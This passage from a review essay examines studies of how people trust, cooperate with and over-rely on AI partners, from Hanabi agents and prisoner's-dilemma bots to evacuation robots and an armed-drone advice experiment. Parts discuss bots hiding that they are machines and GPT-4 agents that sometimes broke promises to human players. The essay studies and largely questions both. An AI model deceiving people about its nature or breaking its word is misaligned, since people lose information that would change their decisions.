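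With only 29 participants, a modest difference in scores could have gone undetected, but there is little sign that it would have favoured SmartBot. Of the five people whose totals differed most between partners, four scored higher with Other-Play. One participant played three games with each partner, scoring 70 points in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. If those games were typical, choosing SmartBot would lower that person's score by almost 12 points a game.

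The result for trust is less certain than the result for preference. People reported a difference in trust when they compared the two partners directly, but their answers to the trust question after each game did not differ significantly between partners.

Experienced players rated Other-Play much more harshly than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult when a partner plays in unfamiliar ways. Experts also have more conventions that a partner can break. This matters outside games because the first people to use a new system at work are often experts.

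Siu and colleagues explain these reactions with two terms from research on robot motion. A partner is legible if its actions show what it intends, and predictable if its actions match what people expect. In Hanabi, hinting a 1 at the start is legible because any 1 is playable then, so the partner can see the reason for the hint. A player who always discards their oldest card is predictable. Someone who plays a hundred games with an agent may learn that its "blue" hint means "leftmost", which makes the agent more predictable to them, but the hint is still meaningless to a newcomer.

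### Building conventions from literal hints

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method that avoids arbitrary codes. The first agent, level 1, learns to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. A hint then conveys little beyond its literal content. In the example above, level 1 would estimate about a 22% chance that the red card is playable and would normally keep it.

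When level 1 gives hints, though, it favours ones that would help a partner who takes them literally. Level 2 trains on the assumption that its partner's past moves came from level 1, so it can learn that a hinted card is more likely to be playable than the hint literally implies. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way, and so on. The conventions develop from the hints' literal meanings, so someone else can work them out.

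In theory, the method leads every training run to the same policy. In practice, level 4 agents scored almost as well with separately trained level 4 agents (23.9 on average) as with copies of themselves (24.2). Agents at higher levels also make plays that look riskier. By the measure used for the human players, level 1 was expected to fail on 7.8% of its plays and failed on 6.3%, while level 5 was expected to fail on 24.1% and failed on 2.4%.

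Even level 5 doesn't play quite like a person. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compared these agents with players from the same website. Some of the players use a convention called the finesse, in which a player hints at one card to get their partner to play another, whose position in the hand they have agreed on beforehand. Fukushima and Puphal looked at cards that had received no hints and that people played right after a colour hint about another card. Based on the literal content of the hints, 69.6% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7% did. Level 5 rarely plays this way. A player who tried a finesse with it would probably get no response and might conclude that it was incompetent, even though it averages 24.2 points per game and the human pairs averaged 18.5.

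### What 241 players thought of their partners

The laboratory behind the SmartBot experiment later ran a larger one. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people played four games with each of two agents drawn from a pool of eight. Participants earned an extra dollar for every point of their average game score, and they rated each partner on teamwork, trust, predictability and similar qualities.

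Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people don't dislike learned partners in general. Participants now rated Other-Play and SmartBot about equally. The 2025 paper says this agrees with the earlier experiment, but the earlier participants had clearly preferred SmartBot. Experience may explain the difference, since most of the earlier participants described themselves as experts, and the novices among them had also rated the two partners similarly.

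The team's score was only weakly related to the ratings. The correlation was 0.35, so scores accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. One of the eight agents moved at random, and without it the correlation fell to 0.20, or about 4% of the variation. The relationship was weak partly because a Hanabi score depends on the deal and the person's own play as well as on the partner.

Siu and colleagues say that an agent's average score with AI partners predicted people's ratings better than its score with people did, but the evidence for this is thin. Without the random agent, the ratings' correlation with the self-play score was 0.17, lower than the 0.20 for games with people. The correlation with an agent's score alongside separately trained versions of itself was slightly higher, at 0.23, but that figure covers only the learned agents. Each agent also has just one average score with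 AI partners, so these comparisons depend on a handful of agents, however many people rated them.

### Throwing away a good card

Siu and colleagues also counted moves that look irrational, such as discarding a card that the agent knows it could play. Playing the card would earn a point, so discarding it is always a mistake if you look only one move ahead, but it can make sense over two moves.

Suppose the red stack is at 1 and the team has no hint tokens left. The agent knows from earlier hints that it holds a red 2, and the person knows that they hold the other red 2.

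| The agent's move | The person's next move | Result after both moves |
|---|---|---|
| Plays its red 2 | Discards their red 2, which is now useless | 1 point, 1 hint token |
| Discards its red 2 | Plays their red 2 | 1 point, 1 hint token |
| Discards its red 2 | Discards their red 2 as well | 0 points, 2 hint tokens, and red can never get past 1 |

The first two rows end the same way, but in the second the team gets the token a turn earlier. If the person can see that the agent is about to throw away the only blue 5, they can use the token to warn it and play the red 2 later. In the third row, the person concludes from the discard that red 2s are worthless, and the team loses four possible points. Whether the discard is a good move therefore depends on how the partner interprets it.

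Participants could press a button to mark their partner's moves as questionable. Of the discards they marked, 13% were of cards the agent had enough information to identify as playable. Such discards made up less than 1% of moves when the non-random agents played with one another, so people probably notice them. But people marked the other 87% for some other reason.

The 2025 paper shows a correlation between discarding known playable cards and lower teamwork ratings. Its data fall well short of supporting its claim that a rise of one percentage point in these discards causes a 9-point drop in a rating with a maximum of 35. Apart from the random agent, no agent made such discards on more than about 0.5% of its turns. SmartBot made them more often than Other-Play (0.4% against 0.1%), so they can't explain why the earlier participants preferred SmartBot.

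Siu and colleagues recommend training agents to avoid moves that look irrational, or explaining these moves to people beforehand. Avoiding such moves means losing some good ones, but that is worthwhile if people would otherwise stop cooperating, as some participants did in 2021 when they gave up on Other-Play.

### Measuring perceived cooperation

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) develops a scale for perceived cooperativity. People use it to rate whether a partner made its aims clear, behaved predictably and responded to guidance, among other things. Their ratings can show what they find wrong with a partner, which a questionnaire about trust doesn't. A second scale measures how much people felt that they and their partner were a team.

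In one of their studies, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners. On the first scale, which runs from 1 to 6, the average was 4.1 for another person, 3.7 for a rule-based agent and 2.4 for a learned agent. The learned agent had trained only by playing with the rule-based one, so it had little preparation for playing with anyone else.

The small gap between the human and the rule-based agent may not reflect how they played, because participants learned whether their partner was human before they filled in the questionnaire. This knowledge can't explain the much larger gap between the two agents. But ratings on this scale correlated strongly with ratings of competence (correlations of 0.67 to 0.84 in the Hanabi games), so a low rating may mean that a partner is hard to read, that it plays badly, or both. To tell these apart, researchers need to report these ratings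 together with game scores and compare partners of similar skill.

### Showing people what the agent intends

If people distrust agents they can't read, designers could display the agent's intentions. Hanabi's rules forbid this, but designers can easily do it in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, fetch ingredients and deliver dishes under a time limit. Fukushima and colleagues cite work by Micah Carroll and others showing that agents trained by self-play also fail in this game when paired with people.

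Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, had 60 people play 50 short rounds of Overcooked with an agent that followed a simple planning algorithm. Half of them saw the agent's intentions at three levels, from its overall goal down to its next movement. These people trusted the agent more and thought it contributed more to the team. They also pressed fewer keys while making about as many useful moves, but their scores were no better.

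The paper also reports that participants delegated more, but they had no way to hand over control. Le Guillou and colleagues treat the rating of the agent's contribution as a measure of delegation, and the display affected that rating more than it affected the agent's measured share of the work. The trust result is borderline. The published p-value of 0.028 fits a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold.

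If the effect is real, it is not clearly an improvement. The agent was equally capable in both groups, and scores tended to be higher when people thought it had contributed less, which suggests that they did better working alone than coordinating with it. A display that increases trust in such an agent may lead people to trust it too much. The result also doesn't support Mayer and colleagues' suggestion that predictability helps cooperation more directly than it helps trust, since trust went up but performance didn't.

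An agent can also show what it thinks the person intends. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested this in a game where a person walks to one of several work stations and an agent has to bring the right tool. The agent doesn't know which station the person is heading for, so whenever the person moves away from one, it multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With two equally likely stations, one step away from the first lowers its probability to 4.8% and raises the second's to 95.2%, just above the 95% at which the agent sets off.

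Some participants always saw which stations the agent still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and the rest never saw it. Among the 279 people in the analysis, the display made no significant difference to the number of steps, the time taken, satisfaction or workload. According to the abstract, sharing goals "fosters trust", but the study did not measure trust. Its evidence that the display improved people's view of the collaboration comes from written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked.

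The display may have given people little new information, because the agent's movements already showed roughly where it thought the person was going, and most participants in every group noticed that it followed their direction. In Mercado's experiment, by contrast, people had to decide whether to accept a plan, and the extra information about unmanned vehicles helped them do so.

Hanabi players have much more to gain from knowing what a partner means, and human players learn this by agreeing on conventions before a game and reviewing their moves afterwards. Siu and colleagues gave participants no briefing on their partner's conventions in either experiment. A fairer test of Other-Play would give people a short list of its habits before the first game. Someone would first have to identify those habits, which is probably easier for an agent whose conventions developed from literal hints.

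## Money games: cooperating with a partner known to be a machine

Players of Hanabi and Overcooked share one score, so neither can gain by letting the other down, but a driver can gain by pushing past a car that has slowed to make room. Economists study such conflicts of interest with games played for money. Researchers have used these games to test the effects of telling people that their partner is a machine and of telling them how it plays.

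### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The points below come from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), in which participants earned £0.08 per point. Each cell lists the person's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| Person defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

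A person earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, they get 17 points each instead of the 30 each they would get by both cooperating. Someone who cooperates with a partner they will meet only once is giving up money.

Repeating the game changes the incentives because the partner can respond. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. This table gives a person's average total against three kinds of partner.

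| How the partner plays | Person always cooperates | Person always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 150 | 185 |
| Cooperates first, then copies the person's last move ("tit-for-tat") | 150 | 105 |
| Always defects | 0 | 85 |

Knowing how a machine plays can lead people to cooperate with it or to exploit it. Cooperating earns them more if the machine plays tit-for-tat, while exploiting it earns them more if it cooperates no matter what they do.

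### Bots that passed as people

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma online. Half played with another person and half with a bot. The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. In each group, the researchers told about half the participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the rest the opposite. This let them separate the effect of how the bot played from the effect of what participants were told.

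People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. The difference arose mainly because cooperation between humans declined during the game, while cooperation with bots held steady. But people cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a bot. Disclosing that a partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. For much of the game, people cooperated less with a partner they knew was a bot than with one they knew was human.

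The label made no significant difference in the first round, when people knew nothing else about their partner. It did in the second and third rounds, even when the partner had cooperated. People therefore don't seem to have started out much more suspicious of bots, but they responded less generously to what the bots did.

The bot's own learning may have widened the gap later. S++ keeps a target for the points it earns and lowers the target when its partner defects, which makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The target fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, so some of the drop in cooperation after disclosure may come from each side reacting to the other.

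The researchers also told 190 people that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat it like a human. These participants behaved much like those who didn't get this advice. The advice was probably sound, since people who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58). But the researchers didn't tell participants why it would help, for example that the bot punishes people who keep defecting.

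How a partner is labelled can affect cooperation even when the same system plays every game. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people played with a language model that the researchers introduced variously as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. The label affected most of the cooperative behaviour the researchers measured.

### Doubt or exploitation

Researchers call this lower cooperation the machine penalty. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner describe it as a recurrent finding in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), and point out that people can expect a machine to cooperate without feeling obliged to return the favour. Someone who defects against a machine may doubt that it will cooperate, or be confident that it will and take advantage of that.

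The trust game can separate these motives. The first player either ends the game, which gives each player 30 points, or passes. If the first player passes, the second either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. A first player who doubts the second will end the game. The second player has no reason for doubt, because the first has already cooperated, so taking the 100 points is exploitation.

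In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan each play either this game or a prisoner's dilemma once, and compared the results with those of 604 people in the United States from their earlier work. Participants knew whether their partner was a human or an AI agent, and the agent cooperated as often as human players in the same role had.

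| Share who cooperated | US, with a human | US, with AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

American first players passed to the AI about as often as to a human, so they apparently trusted it as much. But American second players were less than half as likely to cooperate with the AI as with a human. This is strong evidence of exploitation, and doubt can't explain it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern across nine experiments. People expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans, and cooperated less with them only when it served their own interests.

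Americans exploit the machine often enough that cooperating with them lowers its score. An AI first player that passes to an American earns 0.34 × 70, or about 24 points on average, which is less than the 30 it gets by ending the game. With a Japanese second player it earns about 39. A designer who cared only about the agent's score would have it end the game when paired with an American.

In Japan, second players cooperated somewhat less with the AI than with humans. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed, so the results don't rule out that people there sometimes exploit machines. The evidence for a difference between the countries is stronger, at least in the trust game, where the gap between human and AI partners was significantly smaller in Japan.

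Guilt may be part of the reason. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a human rated their guilt at 1.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for those who had exploited an AI. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI and about the same after exploiting a human. However, the researchers asked about guilt only after the game, so these averages may leave out the people who would have felt worst about exploiting their partner, since they may have cooperated instead.

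The AI couldn't spend its points and no human received them, so taking 100 of them arguably harmed nobody, and the Americans' clear conscience may have been reasonable. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its earnings went to another person. A self-driving taxi resembles that case, because its passenger loses time whenever other drivers refuse to let it in. In *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release from LMU, the Munich university where several of the researchers work, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy warns that such refusals could add up to traffic jams.

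### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

Language models can talk with people before a game and make promises. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,152 students in China. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always earned more, and changed partners every round, so no partner could retaliate. Before each choice, the players sent each other two messages. Half the students knew whether their partners were humans or machines, and the rest knew only that a partner could be either.

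The agents ran on GPT-4 with one of three personas. Selfish agents tried to maximise their own score, cooperative agents tried to help their partner, and fair agents balanced their own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for their own. None of them were instructed to cooperate or to keep promises.

Students who knew what their partners were cooperated about as much with the fair agents as with humans. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents than with humans, and about a full standard deviation less with the selfish ones.

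Cooperative agents did worse than fair agents because students more often agreed to cooperate with them and then broke their word. Distrust can't explain this, since the cooperative agents always kept their promises and students rated them as more trustworthy than human partners. Among students who played with cooperative agents, some guessed that most others in their position had exploited the agents, and some guessed that most had cooperated in return. Students who played with fair agents expected much more cooperation from others in their position. Of the beliefs and impressions measured, what students expected of one another was the most closely linked to their own cooperation.

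Fair agents reached agreements with students more often than pairs of humans did. They usually kept these agreements but occasionally broke them. According to *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, people who read the agents' reasoning attributed most of these breaches to avoiding risk or an unequal result. Wang and colleagues think students recognised strong reciprocity, a human pattern of cooperating with others but stopping when they don't cooperate in return. Money can't explain the students' response, because cooperating earns less on average when a partner might defect.

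Wang and colleagues report that students cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. This doesn't show that designers should add a few broken promises to a cooperative agent, because the result pools three personas that also differed in their aims and messages, and nobody varied promise-breaking by itself.

Some of the machine penalty remained, as students still broke more promises to fair agents than to humans. Total cooperation was similar, probably because students made more agreements with the agents than with humans.

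### One conversation is enough

Anwar and Georgalos used GPT-5.2 without a special persona in the repeated game described above. Their 234 participants knew whether they were playing the AI or another person. Without chat, they cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. People who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people who chatted with the AI that often.

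The AI nearly always began by cooperating, with or without chat, but without chat only 50% to 65% of people cooperated in the first round. Chat therefore probably worked by changing what people expected from the AI, which suggests that doubt about whether it would cooperate was the main obstacle in this game. Exploitation mattered less because the AI mostly played tit-for-tat, so someone who kept defecting would have earned about 105 points instead of 150.

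The experiment can't show that chat removed a machine penalty, because no pairs of humans played without chat. The AI's 8-point lead over human partners is also uncertain. People had 120 seconds per round to chat with the AI, to allow for its delays, but only 40 seconds with a human, and the two groups came from different universities. The no-chat group and the groups that chatted with the AI also came from different universities, though that is unlikely to explain a 35-point rise.

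### Agents that announce their strategy

An agent can also tell people how it will play. *Effects of Agents' Transparency on Teamwork* (Tulli, Correia and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a public-goods game, a social dilemma for a group. One person and two agents formed a band that had to release five albums. From the second round on, each player improved either their instrument, which helped the band, or their marketing, which increased only their own profit.

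Some pairs of agents always helped the band, some helped only after an album had failed, and some helped only if the person did. In half the conditions, the agents announced their rule, for example by saying they would always improve their instrument. In the other half, they mentioned only their current move. The table shows people's average trust on a seven-point scale.

| The agents' strategy | Current move only | Strategy announced |
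|---|---|---|
| Always help | 5.98 | 4.90 |
| Help only after a failure | 3.81 | 4.89 |
| Help only if the person does | 4.95 | 5.51 |

Announcing the agents' strategy had no detectable effect on how often people cooperated. Its effect on trust differed significantly between strategies. It appeared to lower trust in the agents that always helped and raise trust in the others. The drop is surprising because these agents had just promised to do what the band needed. Tulli and colleagues suggest that unconditional help may have seemed unlike human behavior, but they acknowledge that this doesn't explain why people also felt less attached to the group.

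These results are weak evidence. The researchers excluded a third of their 120 participants, one condition had only six people left, and the reported group sizes add up to 69 although the analysis supposedly covers 80. They also collected the data with and without announcements separately, so the two sets of participants may have differed. Given the payoffs, one would expect people to exploit an agent more if it announces unconditional help and to cooperate with it more if it announces tit-for-tat. The experiment was too small to rule out either effect.

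Letting players reward and punish one another gives people a more direct reason not to exploit a machine. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports a public-goods game with nearly 2,000 people. Either rewards or punishments alone increased people's cooperation with partners they believed were machines, but only the two together removed the machine penalty. The combination was inefficient when people believed their partners were human.

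### Disclosure when it costs cooperation

If people cooperate less with a known machine, its owner has a reason to hide what it is. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues take this option seriously and compare it to orchestra auditions held behind a screen, where the jury agrees not to see who is playing so that it will choose better. People might likewise accept hidden bots in return for smoother interactions. But a bot can't ask for permission during an interaction without revealing what it is, so people would have to agree in advance to be deceived as a general policy.

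The comparison with orchestras is weaker than it looks, because the audition screen protects musicians from discrimination, while Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues acknowledge that nobody owes a machine fairness. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hopes people will have a right to know they are dealing with a bot in most situations, and at least wherever doing so could cause material or psychological harm.

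The money games suggest another reason to tell people when they are playing with a machine. Someone deciding whether to share 140 points or keep 100 may reasonably care whether the other player is a person who will go home with nothing. Hiding that the player is a bot gets their cooperation by withholding a fact that would have changed their decision. This is true even if they earn more by cooperating.

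Hidden bots could also make people less cooperative with one another. In the 2019 experiment, people cooperated less with human partners whom the researchers had falsely labelled as bots. If bots regularly passed as people, anyone negotiating by text would have reason to suspect that their partner was a bot, and would cooperate somewhat less with real people as a result.

Disclosing that an agent is a machine doesn't always reduce cooperation much. Wang and colleagues got the same main results whether or not they told students which partners were machines, so a fair agent had little to gain from hiding what it was. Designers can seek cooperation openly by letting an agent talk first and having it respond when people defect. They could also disclose who loses money when the agent does, which none of these experiments tried.

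## An evacuation robot and driver-assistance cars: relying on a machine in danger

A player who misjudges a bot in a money game loses a few pence, but someone who follows a faulty robot through a burning building, or looks away from the road because the car is steering itself, may die. In a well-known experiment with a guide robot, people were no more careful despite the higher stakes.

### Twenty-six people and a smoky hallway

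In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology staged a fire. According to the university's press release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer, usually a student, to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It guided half the participants in the main experiment badly, for example by entering the wrong room and circling it twice.

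Once the participant was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, which now had its red lights on. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it get lost. Robinette had expected people not to follow a robot that had guided them badly. The 26 exclude two people who, according to Ubergizmo (2016), never left the conference room. The group that had seen the robot fail was also small, with only 13 people. Even if only 80% of people would follow such a robot, all 13 people in a group that size would follow it about one time in 18.

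It is debatable whether these 26 people trusted the robot too much. The smoke was in the hallway they had entered through, and the robot was pointing to a real exit. Following it was reasonable, even for someone who thought it navigated poorly.

The follow-up conditions are better evidence of over-trust. In some, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. In another, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in.

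According to the totals Robinette gave R&D World for *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed, so 11 of the 16 people in the follow-ups must have followed and the other five must not have. In a later account by the same group, one more person followed or waited. Mistakes during the emergency were the only thing the researchers found that made people doubt the robot. Even then, some headed for the dark room, and most did not go back the way they had come.

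### Authority, attention or good manners

The researchers suggested that people had come to see the robot as an authority figure, and that they are more likely to obey one when time is short. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, also thought people believe robots "know more about the world than they really do". A participant might reasonably assume that a building's emergency robot has a map of the exits or can detect where the fire is. This would be trust in the robot's purpose, in Lee and See's sense, and it seems to have outweighed what people had seen of its performance. That is surprising, because people who watched Soh and colleagues' household robot readily generalised from one navigation task to another.

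Wagner (2018), in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon*, suggests that people may instead have followed the robot without weighing their options. Many said afterwards that they had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. A person who sees only one way out has not decided to trust the robot by following it. When the researchers asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said that following it showed they had. Wagner suspects that they inferred this afterwards from what they had done.

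The obvious objection is that participants guessed the fire was staged. Several explained the danger away as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other possibilities from the 2016 paper, including that participants may have been polite or may have thought they had to follow the robot to finish the study. This problem is hard to avoid. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that a fake emergency has to convince people who know they are in an experiment, without putting anyone who panics at risk.

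Wagner replies that participants followed the robot whether or not they said the emergency had seemed realistic. This is some evidence that disbelief was not the only cause, though people may have followed for different reasons, some from fear and some from good manners. He also summarises a study that avoids the problem because its participants did not know they were taking part in research. A robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Fifteen people identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway, though they are unlikely to have trusted it. People sometimes do what a robot asks because refusing is awkward or because they don't stop to think, so the number who follow a robot out of a building is a poor measure of how many trust it.

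### The opposite result on a screen

Online, the same research group found that people do lose trust in a robot that makes mistakes. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people find their way out of two virtual mazes and asked before each one whether they wanted a robot guide. A good guide reached the exit within 30 seconds. One bad guide took 90 seconds, and another led people to a corner with no exit and stopped. The share of people who said they trusted the robot was 53% lower after a bad guide than after a good one.

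The stakes also affected whether people kept using the robot after it failed. In one version they earned a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly, and in the other their character died if they were too slow. According to Wagner, the share who chose the robot fell by 30% after a failure when money was at stake and by 50% when the character's life was at stake. Some of those who kept using a robot they distrusted said that a bad guide was better than none.

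A simulated emergency on a screen made people more wary of a robot that had performed badly, while smoke in a real hallway seemed to make people ignore the robot's record. The experiments differed in several other ways, though, and the smoke may matter less than the fact that only online participants had to answer a question about whether to use the robot, with its last performance fresh in their minds. If so, people would make more considered decisions if the robot made them stop and choose, though this would take a few seconds.

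The other possible reason is that people take a real building more seriously than a picture of one. Later work supports this to some extent. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed it. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation of this kind in virtual reality, and people's choice of exit, their speed and their trust in the robot closely matched the original. People therefore seem to behave much the same in a simulation as in a building, provided that the simulation is immersive and the situation is the same. Both versions were experiments, so people might still behave differently in a real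 fire.

### "Because I know the closest exit"

A robot can give people a reason to follow it. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested the effect of such explanations online in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. A robot first led each participant to a virtual meeting room by a roundabout route that included a figure of eight around some cubicles. When the emergency began, a crowd of animated figures ran one way and the robot pointed the other. About 60 people saw each version of the robot's message.

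| What the robot's message said | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| Would you like to follow me? | 22% |
| … because I am a robot? | 25% |
| … because I am an emergency robot? | 32% |
| … because I know the closest exit? | 44% |

When the robot gave no message, 78% of people went with the crowd. When it said it knew the closest exit, people split almost evenly between the robot and the crowd. A longer message, in which the robot described its camera and knowledge of the building, persuaded no more people than the short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

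Nayyar and colleagues worry that empty explanations can also persuade people. The message "because I am a robot" explains nothing, but it did only 3 percentage points better than a request with no reason, a difference well within chance. The message about the closest exit illustrates their worry better. The two exits were equally far away, so the robot's best argument gave people no real reason to leave the crowd, and they couldn't check it. Bansal and colleagues' participants were in a similar position when they read explanations of wrong answers. The comparison with no message is weaker than the others because the no-message figures come from an earlier experiment.

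The simulated crowd may have been unusually persuasive. In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar and Wagner (2023) note that the animated figures ran straight for an exit, whereas most real emergencies begin with people confused and looking for information. A robot might have more influence in those first moments than it had in the simulation.

*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) concludes that robots should not guide people during an evacuation but should keep out of their way, citing over-trust and legal and ethical concerns. This would prevent a robot from leading anyone into a blocked room, but it would also give up any help a good robot guide could provide, and people do not evacuate well by themselves. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports that some people were still at their desks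 six hours after the evacuation of the World Trade Center began in 1993. In 2001, announcements there told people to go back to their desks, so official human instructions can be dangerously wrong too. Robinette proposes that robots tell people when not to trust them, but the follow-up in which an experimenter said that the robot had broken down suggests that telling people once, beforehand, isn't enough.

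### Giving way to a random opinion

Over-reliance doesn't require time pressure, because people also defer to a robot when they can take as long as they like. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, heard a humanoid robot agree or disagree, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

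The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, but they didn't know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random. They reversed their judgement 58% of the time when it disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 54% after a disagreement.

These figures also show that participants were selective about when they gave way to the robot. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, they must have reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were guessing, and they were less confident in the answers they reversed. But they started with far more right answers than wrong ones, so they still changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

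Deferring to the robot would have been sensible if it had been accurate. If someone thinks they are 55% likely to be right and the robot is 70% likely to be right, then when they disagree, either the person is right and the robot wrong (0.55 × 0.3 = 0.165) or the reverse (0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315). The robot is then about 66% likely to be right, and the person should switch. Participants rated their initial confidence at 55 out of 100 on average. That scale does not measure probability, but the average suggests that many of them underrated their own answers. They also had no evidence that the robot was accurate, and they couldn't check because the experiment never showed them the right answers.

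Participants did form an impression of the robot's intelligence, and those who rated it as more intelligent deferred to it more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were deferring to its competence and not just its authority. However, participants gave these ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had followed it. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference to their decisions. In a second experiment with virtual robots, people again reversed most of their judgements when the robot disagreed, and they trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one.

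The task modeled a grave decision but did not imitate how armed forces identify targets. Participants were not trained operators, and they could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory of a flashed image. An analyst who could still see the image would have more evidence for disagreeing with the robot.

### Cadets and a robot's moral advice

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked through command exercises for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. Then, in an imaginary war, they had to choose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sparing all the civilians would mean 6 million deaths in total, and sparing all the soldiers would mean 4 million.

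The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead. Of those who had changed their answer, 18 of the 20 with the robot and all 10 with the human changed it again. About two-thirds of the cadets ended up with the answer they had started with.

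The cadets wrote more sceptically about the robot than about the human adviser. One wrote that the robot was a computer program and "does not know moral correctness". Another found it useful for intelligence but not for advice. One cadet called the human adviser an idiot, but nobody questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning. Yet the robot's advice changed about as many answers as the human's. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference.

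It is also unclear how much the advice influenced the cadets, because no group answered the question three times without it. Some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. The dilemma has no correct answer, so these changes can't count as over-reliance in the way that Holbrook's reversals can. But they suggest that asking people whether they trust a machine's moral judgement is a poor way to find out whether that judgement influences them.

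### Driver assistance on public roads

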